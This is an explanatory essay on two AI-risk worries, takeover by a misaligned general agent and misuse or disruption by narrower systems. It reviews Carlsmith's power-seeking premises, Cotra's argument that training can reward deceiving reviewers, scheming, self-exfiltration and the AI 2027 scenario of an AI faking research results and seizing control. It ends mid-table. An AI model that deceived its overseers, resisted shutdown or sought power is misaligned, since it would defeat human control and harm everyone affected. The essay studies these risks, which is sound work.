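# Two Worries About GPT-5-Scale Models: Takeover by a General Agent, and Misuse and Disruption by Systems Short of That

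## How fear of the next model divided in two

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can therefore answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. Within weeks people were arguing about its successor, which they called GPT-5 although it did not yet exist.

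People who feared the next model had two different worries. The takeover worry was that it might become a capable system acting on its own goals, and that such a system could gain power over humanity that people could not take back. The misuse-and-disruption worry was that a strong model could lead to grave harm without having any goals of its own. People could use it to design weapons or harass thousands of strangers, and employers could use it to replace their staff. Public argument in 2023 often mixed the two worries, and the best-known document of that spring did so within a single paragraph.

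### Why people expected a stronger model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 improved greatly on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in some tests and hardly at all in others. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile of human test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th. On the American law school admission test, the score rose from about the 40th percentile to the 88th. But both models got two points out of five on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and both rated below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. GPT-4 still invented facts, could take in only a limited amount of text at once and did not learn from experience. OpenAI called it less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. OpenAI published these limits alongside the scores, which *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series,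 treats as a precedent for later releases.

People had a firmer reason than the jump in exam scores to believe that a GPT-5 would be better still. Researchers had found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in a regular way as developers train it with more computation ("compute"). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to a set of small models, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the rest by the same fraction, which would be about 0.8 if b were −0.1. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after its training run had begun, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

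Loss is an abstract measure that doesn't show what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to forecast a specific skill, the share of short Python programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six bands of difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were good for most bands, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Other abilities could not be forecast. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

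People in 2023 therefore had good grounds for expecting the next model to be stronger, but much weaker grounds for predicting which tasks it would be better at. Both worries draw on this uncertainty, which was probably smaller than it seemed at the time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for tasks on which a model had jumped from guessing to near-perfect scores. They found only a few, including Hindsight Neglect, and the two jumps they describe each came with roughly ten times the training compute or more. Sudden jumps on a single task do happen, but broad ability has tended to rise without them.

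### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Prize, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Elon Musk. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

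Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), that most researchers accepted total training compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. In 2023, "GPT-5" therefore meant the next model up in training compute, whatever its abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

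The signatories justified the pause with four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The first two questions belong to the misuse-and-disruption worry and the last two to the takeover worry, but all four supported the same demand. The letter's references also mix the two worries, with one footnote citing both a paper on how language models might affect the labour market and another asking whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk.

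One of the institute's answers suggests how the two worries could support each other. The institute told readers who thought human-level AI was hype that their view was fine, because malicious actors could do harm with these systems whatever they were called. Its example was a drug-discovery model that researchers had used to generate chemical weapons in 2022. By this reasoning, a reader could reject the takeover worry outright and still have a reason to sign.

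### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supported the letter but disliked that it grouped the two worries together. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) he wrote that questions about propaganda and lost jobs are "fundamentally different" from questions about humanity losing control of the future. He called the first group "AI Safety" and the second, in a deliberately blunt phrase, "AI NotKillEveryoneism". He thought that both were serious and that they "require very different approaches". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the letter's signatories about the same distinction.

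Mowshowitz was also very confident that the letter's drafters had joined the two dangers on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available move that would help prepare for either. Training a frontier model is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, so a handful of companies can be asked to stop. Almost every later step is far easier for a small group to take on its own. His guess fits the institute's remark that present harms and future ones are "not mutually exclusive challenges", but nothing the institute published alongside the letter confirms such a strategy.

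Mowshowitz also had a practical objection. The signatories wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive. He thought this came close to a ban, since no technology with wide social effects could meet such a test in advance. He would have set separate conditions for training and release. Developers should train a powerful system only once they were certain that they could contain it and that it posed no threat to humanity's existence, and they should release it only with a public assessment of its risks. In his view, developers need to take care before building a model that might escape, and when releasing one that might put people out of work. Because the letter merged the two worries, it applied a test about jobs to the decision whether to train at all.

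He was fairly calm about GPT-5 itself. He thought AI was unlikely to be that close to posing an existential threat, and he worried more about the plug-ins and other software that people might attach to a model after its release.

Mowshowitz's division sorts dangers partly by cause and partly by severity, but a danger's severity doesn't always follow from its cause. A chemical attack planned with a chatbot's help would be much worse than a polluted information space but would still fall far short of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, keeps cause and severity on separate scales for a similar reason, and it places mass unemployment among the harms that could become catastrophic. Dividing the worries only by whether the system acts on aims of its own avoids having to decide in advance which is more serious.

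### General, narrow, agent, misaligned

A general system, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most of the cognitive work that a person can, but authors set different thresholds for it. The closest thing to an agreed reference is the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 independent experts help to write. Its latest edition (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A model that outperformed nearly every professional in many fields but failed at enough ordinary tasks could meet DeepMind's threshold and miss the report's.

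A system below the bar is non-general. People often call such systems "narrow", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that word for a tool that does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A language model can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a program, yet it may still count as non-general because its abilities are so uneven, or "jagged". At the end of 2025, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. GPT-4 had the same profile, with a high bar exam score and very poor results in competitive programming.

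Much policy writing uses "general-purpose AI" for any system that can handle a variety of tasks. GPT-4 was general-purpose in that sense, though it was not a general agent. Bengio and colleagues extend the term to models that predict protein structure, since researchers can adapt these to related problems. Someone who says that narrow AI could help a poisoner may therefore mean a specialised chemistry model or an ordinary chatbot, and the two claims need different evidence.

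An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without instruction at each step. A language model on its own produces an output in response to an input. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or the means to run commands, and returns the results so it can choose its next action. This is why Mowshowitz watched plug-ins. Agency and generality are separate properties, since an agent may be good at software and useless at everything else, and a very broad model may do nothing until somebody types a question.

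Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment includes behaviour much milder than takeover, though writers sometimes treat the two as the same worry. Shah and colleagues, for example, count sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever view the user has just stated. Most misaligned behaviour is similarly minor. The takeover worry concerns a misaligned agent that can also defeat people who try to stop it.

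### Four risk areas, and where job loss goes

Two years after the letter, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind divided harms differently, into four areas based on what a developer would have to do about them. They therefore distinguished the areas mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent.

| Risk area | How the harm comes about | An example | Nearest worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Misuse and disruption |
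| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Confident answers that the system "knows" to be wrong | Takeover, at the severe end |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair | Neither squarely |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Misinformation and growing inequality make a democracy harder to run | Mostly misuse and disruption |

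Here, a system does something "knowingly" if the relevant information is present somewhere in the model or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. By this definition, the researchers can treat a hidden bias against some loan applicants as misalignment, but a joke is only a mistake if it hurts because nobody told the system the user was at a funeral.

The scheme supports Mowshowitz on his main point. DeepMind plans to keep malicious users away from dangerous abilities through refusals, restricted access and protection of the model against theft. To guard against the model itself, it plans to train the model better and then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training failed. But Shah and colleagues warn that the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle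 out a copy of itself, which is both misuse and misalignment.

Job loss, one of the letter's four questions, is not named among the examples in DeepMind's paper. The closest are a remark that AI may undermine people's sense of achievement as it does more of their work, and another about growing inequality. By the paper's definitions, though, mass unemployment caused by many firms replacing their clerks with software would be a structural risk, meaning a harm that no human or AI intended and that built up slowly enough for society to have time to respond. It fits none of the other categories, because the firms are not misusing the software, the software is doing what its developer meant it to do, and nobody has made an error. The paper leaves structural risks out of its scope, on the ground that they often need new norms or institutions and that an AI developer can do little about them alone.

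Other classifications put job loss in the same place under a different label. Grey and Segerie divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and list mass unemployment as systemic. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and class labour market effects as systemic and loss of control as a malfunction. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys many such schemes, including one with two branches much like Mowshowitz's, and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". He proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human, an AI or both caused it. A chemical attack, for example, is intentional and caused by a human.

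The misuse-and-disruption worry combines two worries, that AI will help a poisoner and that it will displace a clerk, which have little in common except that neither involves an AI with aims of its own. They need different remedies, since a filter that refuses questions about nerve agents does nothing for the clerk and retraining schemes do nothing about the poisoner. The boundary of the takeover worry is also unclear. Shah and colleagues list among their structural risks a gradual loss of human control, in which AI systems take on more and more political and economic responsibility without any one of them having rebelled. The two-way division is still useful for separating arguments that depend on an AI system's aims from those that do not, but it is a poor guide to how many kinds of remedy there are.

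### What GPT-5 turned out to be

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two and a half years after the letter. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a general-purpose model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system built around several models of different sizes, with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. The distinction would have mattered for applying the letter's test, which concerned a single model and its training compute. By 2025, progress was coming less from the size of the main training run alone and more from further training afterward and from letting models use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. A threshold on the main training run could have missed part of that gain.

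GPT-5 did not lead to an AI takeover. Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They were less reassuring about biological weapons, noting that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, to which these findings may not apply.

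## The case that a general agent would take power

The argument behind the takeover worry is older than GPT-4 and doesn't depend on any particular model. It runs roughly as follows. Companies will build capable agents because such agents are useful. Training will leave some of them with aims nobody intended. Power helps with almost any aim, so these agents will have a reason to seek it. An agent that understands its situation can hide its aims until people can no longer stop it, and people who lose power this way will not get it back.

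None of these steps is absurd, but a reasonable person could doubt any of them. The people who have worked on the argument longest put the probability that all the steps hold anywhere from a few per cent to near certainty.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful version of this case is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises about what would happen by 2070 and puts a probability on each.

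Carlsmith's premises concern systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough for them to understand what gaining power would do for them. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but models only the game. Carlsmith calls systems with all three properties APS systems, referred to here as "strategic agents".

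| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed agents do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
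| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%, then raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

He had doubts about the second premise because plenty of valuable work, such as translating text or classifying proteins, seems to need no planning, so an economy might run on specialised tools. So far events have gone against that possibility. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a quarterly review by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. A coding agent needn't be a strategic agent, but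 customers will clearly pay for software that plans.

The third premise is about how developers make these systems. They search through a vast number of possible systems and keep one that behaves well by some measure, without choosing or even seeing its objectives. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to get a system with perfectly safe objectives this way, but a developer only needs one that won't seek power in the situations it will actually meet. Carlsmith gave the premise only 40% because training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and because companies that release a system they don't trust risk lawsuits and public anger.

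A system with the wrong objectives would have reason to seek power, which Carlsmith defines as whatever helps a wide range of agents pursue a wide range of objectives. Money, computers, allies and not being switched off all count. An agent can find these useful without valuing them for their own sake or hating anybody. Agents with very different aims therefore tend to benefit from the same intermediate steps. This is called instrumental convergence, and the whole argument depends on it. It also explains why Carlsmith treats takeover as a different kind of failure from an accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work to prevent the cleanup. Similarly, a faulty system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being fixed.

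Carlsmith was far from sure that such agents would take power. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. He expected smaller failures first, such as agents stealing money or manipulating people, and he expected people to respond. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and nobody clones humans commercially. The response could still fail if abilities grew too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if careful developers fell behind careless ones. An agent might also behave well for a long time after its release because defiance was not yet worth the risk of being caught.

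His first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. If both are true, the probabilities of the remaining four multiply to about 10%. That may still be too low by his own reasoning, because his 40% for the third premise allowed for up to fifty years of research on the problem, and agents that arrive in the 2020s leave very little of that time.

### How ordinary training could teach deception

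Carlsmith's third premise needs an explanation of how a bad aim could survive in a system that its developers had tested at every stage. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known one in *Without specific countermeasures* in 2022. She considered the most straightforward way to build a very powerful AI with few new ideas. In this approach, developers take one large model, give it a wide variety of hard tasks, from writing software to forecasting, and reward it when people judge the results to be good.

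People can only reward what looks good to them. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer gives half a point for an honest report that an experiment failed, a full point for a convincing false report that it worked, and minus one point for a lie that the reviewer catches. If the chance of being caught is *q*, a lie scores 1 − 2*q* on average, so lying scores better than honesty whenever *q* is below a quarter. Better reviewers raise *q* and make fewer lies worthwhile, but the model also gains more from knowing which lies will get through.

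Cotra argues that honesty and the pursuit of reward produce identical behaviour wherever reviewers judge correctly, so those cases can't teach a model to prefer honesty. Where reviewers make mistakes, the reward goes to the model that exploits them. A model that understands its reviewers well will therefore tend to learn what she calls playing the training game, which means doing whatever earns a high score, including looking safe and obliging. When developers catch and penalise a deception, they may teach the model to be honest, but they may equally teach it to deceive more carefully.

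In Cotra's scenario, a model like this behaves well while people hold the power. Its developers then set many copies to work on research that moves too fast for any human to follow. If the model cares about reward, the surest way to keep getting it is to control the computers that record it. If it has come to care about something else, it was obeying only to avoid penalties. Either way, it no longer has a reason to obey once it could win a conflict with its developers.

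As her title indicates, her claim is about what happens *without* specific countermeasures, and she did not argue that none could work. The weakest step in the argument is from pleasing reviewers to plotting against them. A chatbot that flatters its users is already exploiting its reviewers' mistakes, but it plainly isn't planning to take control of their computers. To plot, a model must have a goal beyond its current task and give that goal enough weight to sacrifice other things for it.

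Carlsmith examined that link in a second long report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). He estimated a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods, applied to a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme, would produce one that fakes good behaviour in order to gain power later. He was concerned because a huge variety of goals would give a model the same reason to fake. But he also thought that faking might not be a good way to gain power, and that training might weed out schemers because they have to put effort into scheming that a straightforward model can put into the task.

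There was little direct evidence either way at the time. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found many cases in which systems had satisfied a reward as specified without doing what it was meant to encourage, but no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI has warned about this problem for over two decades. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Carlsmith treats takeover as one possibility among many, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it will happen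 unless something unusual prevents it.

One reason for their confidence is that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can say in advance what a system will end up wanting. Their favourite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had surviving children, and it left us with a taste for sweetness that we now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Nobody could easily have predicted diet drinks from that selection pressure. Similarly, they argue, a system trained to be helpful will end up wanting something only loosely related to helpfulness, and there are far more such goals than goals compatible with our survival.

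The comparison suggests that training can miss its target, but gives little indication of how often it does. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect what they are shaping, test it on trick cases and start again. Carlsmith similarly points out that, in the old analogy between humans and chimpanzees, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced us.

I find their other reason harder to dismiss.

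Developers can test a safety method only on systems too weak to take over, because a failure on a stronger system would leave them no chance to try again. The method then has to work the first time on a system that can take over, which is a crucial difference from every system it was tested on.

How much this counts depends on the gap between the last system that people can correct and the first that they can't. In the discussion beneath *The Problem*, MIRI's own short statement of its case, one critic estimated that three years of nearly human-level systems before superintelligence would make takeover about three times less likely. Lawfare's review of the book listed three questions that it leaves open: what would happen before the first superhuman system, how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, and whether an AI with the wrong aims would win. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complained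 that the book never fully explains some of its premises. The claim that everyone dies depends on firm answers to all of these questions, and the book's answers are firmer than its evidence supports.

### From automated research to takeover

A fast jump in ability would resolve several of these doubts, since it would leave little time for correction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how such a jump might happen. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record.

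In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains agents mainly to speed up its own research. Progress in AI methods runs at four times the normal rate once the agents are better than the company's best programmers, and at 25 times once they are better than its best researchers. At 25 times, a year of progress takes about two weeks. Later systems raise the rate to 250 times normal and then 2,000.

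The early agents sometimes lie, but they don't plot. A later generation develops long-term aims of its own, when the staff no longer understand much of what it does. It tries to make its successor loyal to it, and it falsifies results in research on the internals of AI models that would expose it. The staff find out, and the news leaks. China is only a few months behind, and the company has to choose between continuing to race and going back to a weaker model.

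In the ending where the race continues, the AI uses the rivalry with China to argue for its ever wider use in government and the armed forces, which most officials already want. Once it has built enough robots to do without people, it kills them with a biological weapon. In the other ending, outside researchers join the work, the company switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and a small committee ends up in charge of an obedient superintelligence.

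Each step in the scenario is plausible enough given the one before. But Kokotajlo and colleagues say the full scenario is one of a great many possible paths, and they wrote it partly so that people could check it against events.

People have mostly checked AI 2027's date. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for the key developments, but their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were later because they gave so much weight to later years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives these medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, partly because the team had corrected its forecasting model.

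In April 2026 both men moved their medians earlier again, by about a year and a half, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The largest change came in November, when METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

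A forecast that moves back by years and then forward by years within twenty months is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and even under the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. The forecasters conclude that progress is faster than they thought, but their model was also wrong, and they don't yet know why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under half.

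The larger disagreement is over the feedback loop. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about it. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI systems will fit many years of AI progress into months without more computers. Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not. If Erdil is right, people will probably have much longer to notice trouble and respond, and Carlsmith's fifth premise becomes harder to believe.

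### Why the argument needs a general agent

Taking power from people who don't want to give it up requires several skills. The routes Carlsmith lists include paying or persuading people to do things, influencing politics, developing new technology, coordinating many copies and, in the extreme case, using weapons. An agent would need to plan across all of these for months. A brilliant hacker that couldn't plan would break into a bank, set off an alarm and lose its access. A brilliant persuader that couldn't run outside its developer's computers would depend on people leaving them on. Each missing skill gives people a chance to stop the attempt, which is why the takeover worry has always been about general agents rather than narrow systems such as chess programs.

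The argument is harder to sustain if a single system must be near the best in all these skills at once. AI systems have uneven abilities, and nothing guarantees that any one system will excel at every skill. An economy of specialised tools might never contain a system that does.

Carlsmith's definition already allows for this. It requires superiority at *some* set of powerful tasks, and he says that general or human-level AI isn't necessary. Many smaller systems working together can count as one agent. An agent can also hire people with skills it lacks. Few heads of government can write software or handle a rifle, but they direct people who can. Accomplices may refuse, talk or go to the police, though, so the more an agent relies on them, the more chances people have to catch it.

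*AI 2027* suggests another way around the objection. Its agents begin with a fairly narrow talent for AI research and use it to build successors that are good at everything else. On that view, a developer who watches only for a general agent would miss the dangerous moment, which comes earlier, when a system that may be quite poor at politics or persuasion takes over the research. This argument depends on the feedback loop that Erdil doubts.

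### Does multiplying premises mislead?

Carlsmith's 5% looks like a calculation, and people on both sides distrust it.

Some think that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the final estimate too low. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% on any premise will get at most 53% from six premises and 28% from twelve, even if the extra premises only divide the same events into smaller steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI agents have already done a trillion dollars of damage, a good deal else has probably gone wrong, and a forecaster may not account for that. Takeover could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a strategic agent out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this and said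 he would add a percentage point or two to his estimate.

A forecaster who skips the premises can easily forget how many things have to go wrong for a takeover to happen. Carlsmith noticed that his picture of a takeover was very specific, and that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out false in ways nobody had discussed. He also noticed that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it.

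He tried to meet the first complaint by redoing the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check because he was already used to the earlier numbers. It was more informative to try low and high values for each premise, which gave products from about 1% to about 40%. So we can conclude little more from the 5% figure than that a careful person thought the danger too large to ignore. The premises are more useful than their product because two people who disagree about takeover can use them to find where they disagree.

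### Do trained models have stable aims?

A different objection is that the argument is about the wrong kind of machine. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that language models predict the next element in a sequence and do not pursue goals, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and plan are conventional software that engineers wrote and can understand.

This was a fair description of some early agents, but not of current ones. In a modern agent, the surrounding software mostly passes messages, and the model itself decides what to do next. Developers also train models directly on whether they complete long tasks, much as Cotra imagined, so the agent's steering is also learned in training rather than programmed. By Carlsmith's 2021 definition, a model is an agent when it uses plans to get something done, not when it merely writes out a business plan on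 request.

A subtler doubt is that a model's aims may be real but unsteady, changing with the wording of a request. Carlsmith's argument requires only that treating the system as a planner predicts what it does. The system's aims need not be simple, lasting or the same in all circumstances. He also named confusion about concepts like these as one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. Unsteady aims would reduce the risk of concealment much more than the risk of power-seeking in general. An agent with a passing aim could still grab money or computers while pursuing it, but it could not easily keep up a deception for months, because that requires an aim that persists from one task to the next and that different copies share.

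Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for offering so little evidence for such a large claim. When Erdil raised the behaviour of current models in his conversation with Kokotajlo, the two agreed that these models are mostly well-behaved but disagreed about how much this tells us about far more powerful ones.

The standard reply to evidence that current models behave well is that a model playing Cotra's training game would also behave well. That is true, but believers who rely on this reply too heavily end up with a theory that no good behaviour could count against. Good behaviour in systems too weak to gain from deception is some evidence about what training produces, but it is much weaker evidence about what the same training will produce in a system that could deceive people without being caught. To get better evidence, researchers need to see what a model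 computes internally, or how it acts when it believes nobody is watching.

### GPT-5 or its successors?

Most of the people who made this argument feared later systems than GPT-5. Carlsmith considered the period up to 2070, and Cotra wrote about transformative AI in the next 15 to 30 years. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about superhuman AI, whenever it comes. Even the first major model in *AI 2027* uses 200 times the training compute of GPT-4, and the agent that plots against its makers comes later.

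Kokotajlo came closest to predicting that GPT-5 would seize power, though he fell well short of it. From December 2022 until early 2025, his median date for AGI was 2027, so he must have given some chance to AGI arriving earlier, including with the generation of models that followed GPT-4. The signatories of the pause letter asked for a precaution and made no forecast about the next model.

People who study the feared system have since come to think it is much closer. Paul Christiano helped to invent the technique of training models on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. He was speaking for himself and not for the board (Constantin, 2026,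 *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He fears systems that don't exist yet. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance that, at the current pace, developers will build superintelligence within a year, and he thinks people might then be unable to control it.

Mowshowitz is less alarmed about the coming year. He distinguishes the moment when AI systems are visibly in charge from an earlier point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. In 2023 he was fairly relaxed about GPT-5. He now thinks it is unlikely that humanity will pass that point during 2027, but he considers it a realistic possibility.

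## The case that AI need not be general to do grave harm

An AI system would need many skills and a lasting aim of its own to seize power. But it could help a poisoner just by making the one skill the poisoner lacks easy to obtain, because the poisoner already has the aim and can do the rest. Likewise, a publisher that replaces its translators with a language model to save money needs the model only to translate.

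The worry about misuse and disruption assumes that a machine supplies the skill and a person supplies the purpose. Someone can therefore have good reason to worry even if they believe that AI will never be general or want anything.

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, a short piece in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes this case mainly through the example of a malicious expert who uses a model with strong biological skills to develop a new biological weapon. The model could be hopeless at everything else. AI abilities have grown unevenly so far, so Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

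A model may not need even one outstanding skill to do grave harm. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the pause letter of March 2023 although he thought that language models had little to do with general intelligence. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he explained that he was worried about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. In his view, power matters most, and it often comes down to access. A fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. So a non-general system can be dangerous because it is very good at one harmful thing, or because people trust it with more than it can handle.

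### Carlini's ranking of harms

Some of these harms require more capable models than others, and Carlini (2025) ranks them in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. Nicholas Carlini studies attacks on AI systems, and he wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He was once sceptical of such harms, and in 2019 he went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that the company was being unreasonably cautious about GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 proved harmless, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reason, because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone.

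He thought that models hardly better than those of March 2025 could run scams on a huge scale. Mass surveillance would need slightly better models, and mass unemployment would need quite a bit better ones. Only models that beat people at basically every task would let a lone individual cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. He thought takeover would also require models this capable.

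For the nearer harms, Carlini is less concerned with how intelligent a model is than with how cheap and obedient it is. A government that wants to watch everyone has always had to pay people to do it, and some of them may refuse or go to the press. A model costs far less and, he argues, will do the work without objecting. Like the power-seeking agent described in the last section, criminals and dictators depend on human accomplices who may not cooperate, and AI could free them from that dependence.

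Carlini and Transformer seem to disagree about biological weapons. Carlini puts them near the top of the scale, while Transformer treats them as the obvious danger from a narrow system. But Transformer has in mind an expert who needs help with one part of the job, and Carlini an ordinary person who needs help with nearly all of it. A system must therefore be more general to help an attacker who can do less alone. Carlini may also have overestimated how capable a system must be to help such a person, because within months of his essay AI companies were releasing models that they could not rule out would help novices.

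Carlini also concludes that takeover is strictly less likely than the other harms and would come strictly after them. He therefore thinks people should start with the nearer dangers, which are easier to believe in, and extend the safeguards later. This is reasonable if abilities rise slowly, but he concedes that it fails if a system goes from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks. A smaller problem is that although a model that could take over could presumably also run scams, the scams wouldn't necessarily happen first. Good spam filters might stop them without preventing a takeover.

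### Uplift: more skill or more attempts

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources, such as a search engine or a textbook. One way to see how uplift affects total harm is to multiply the number of attempts people make in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success does. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
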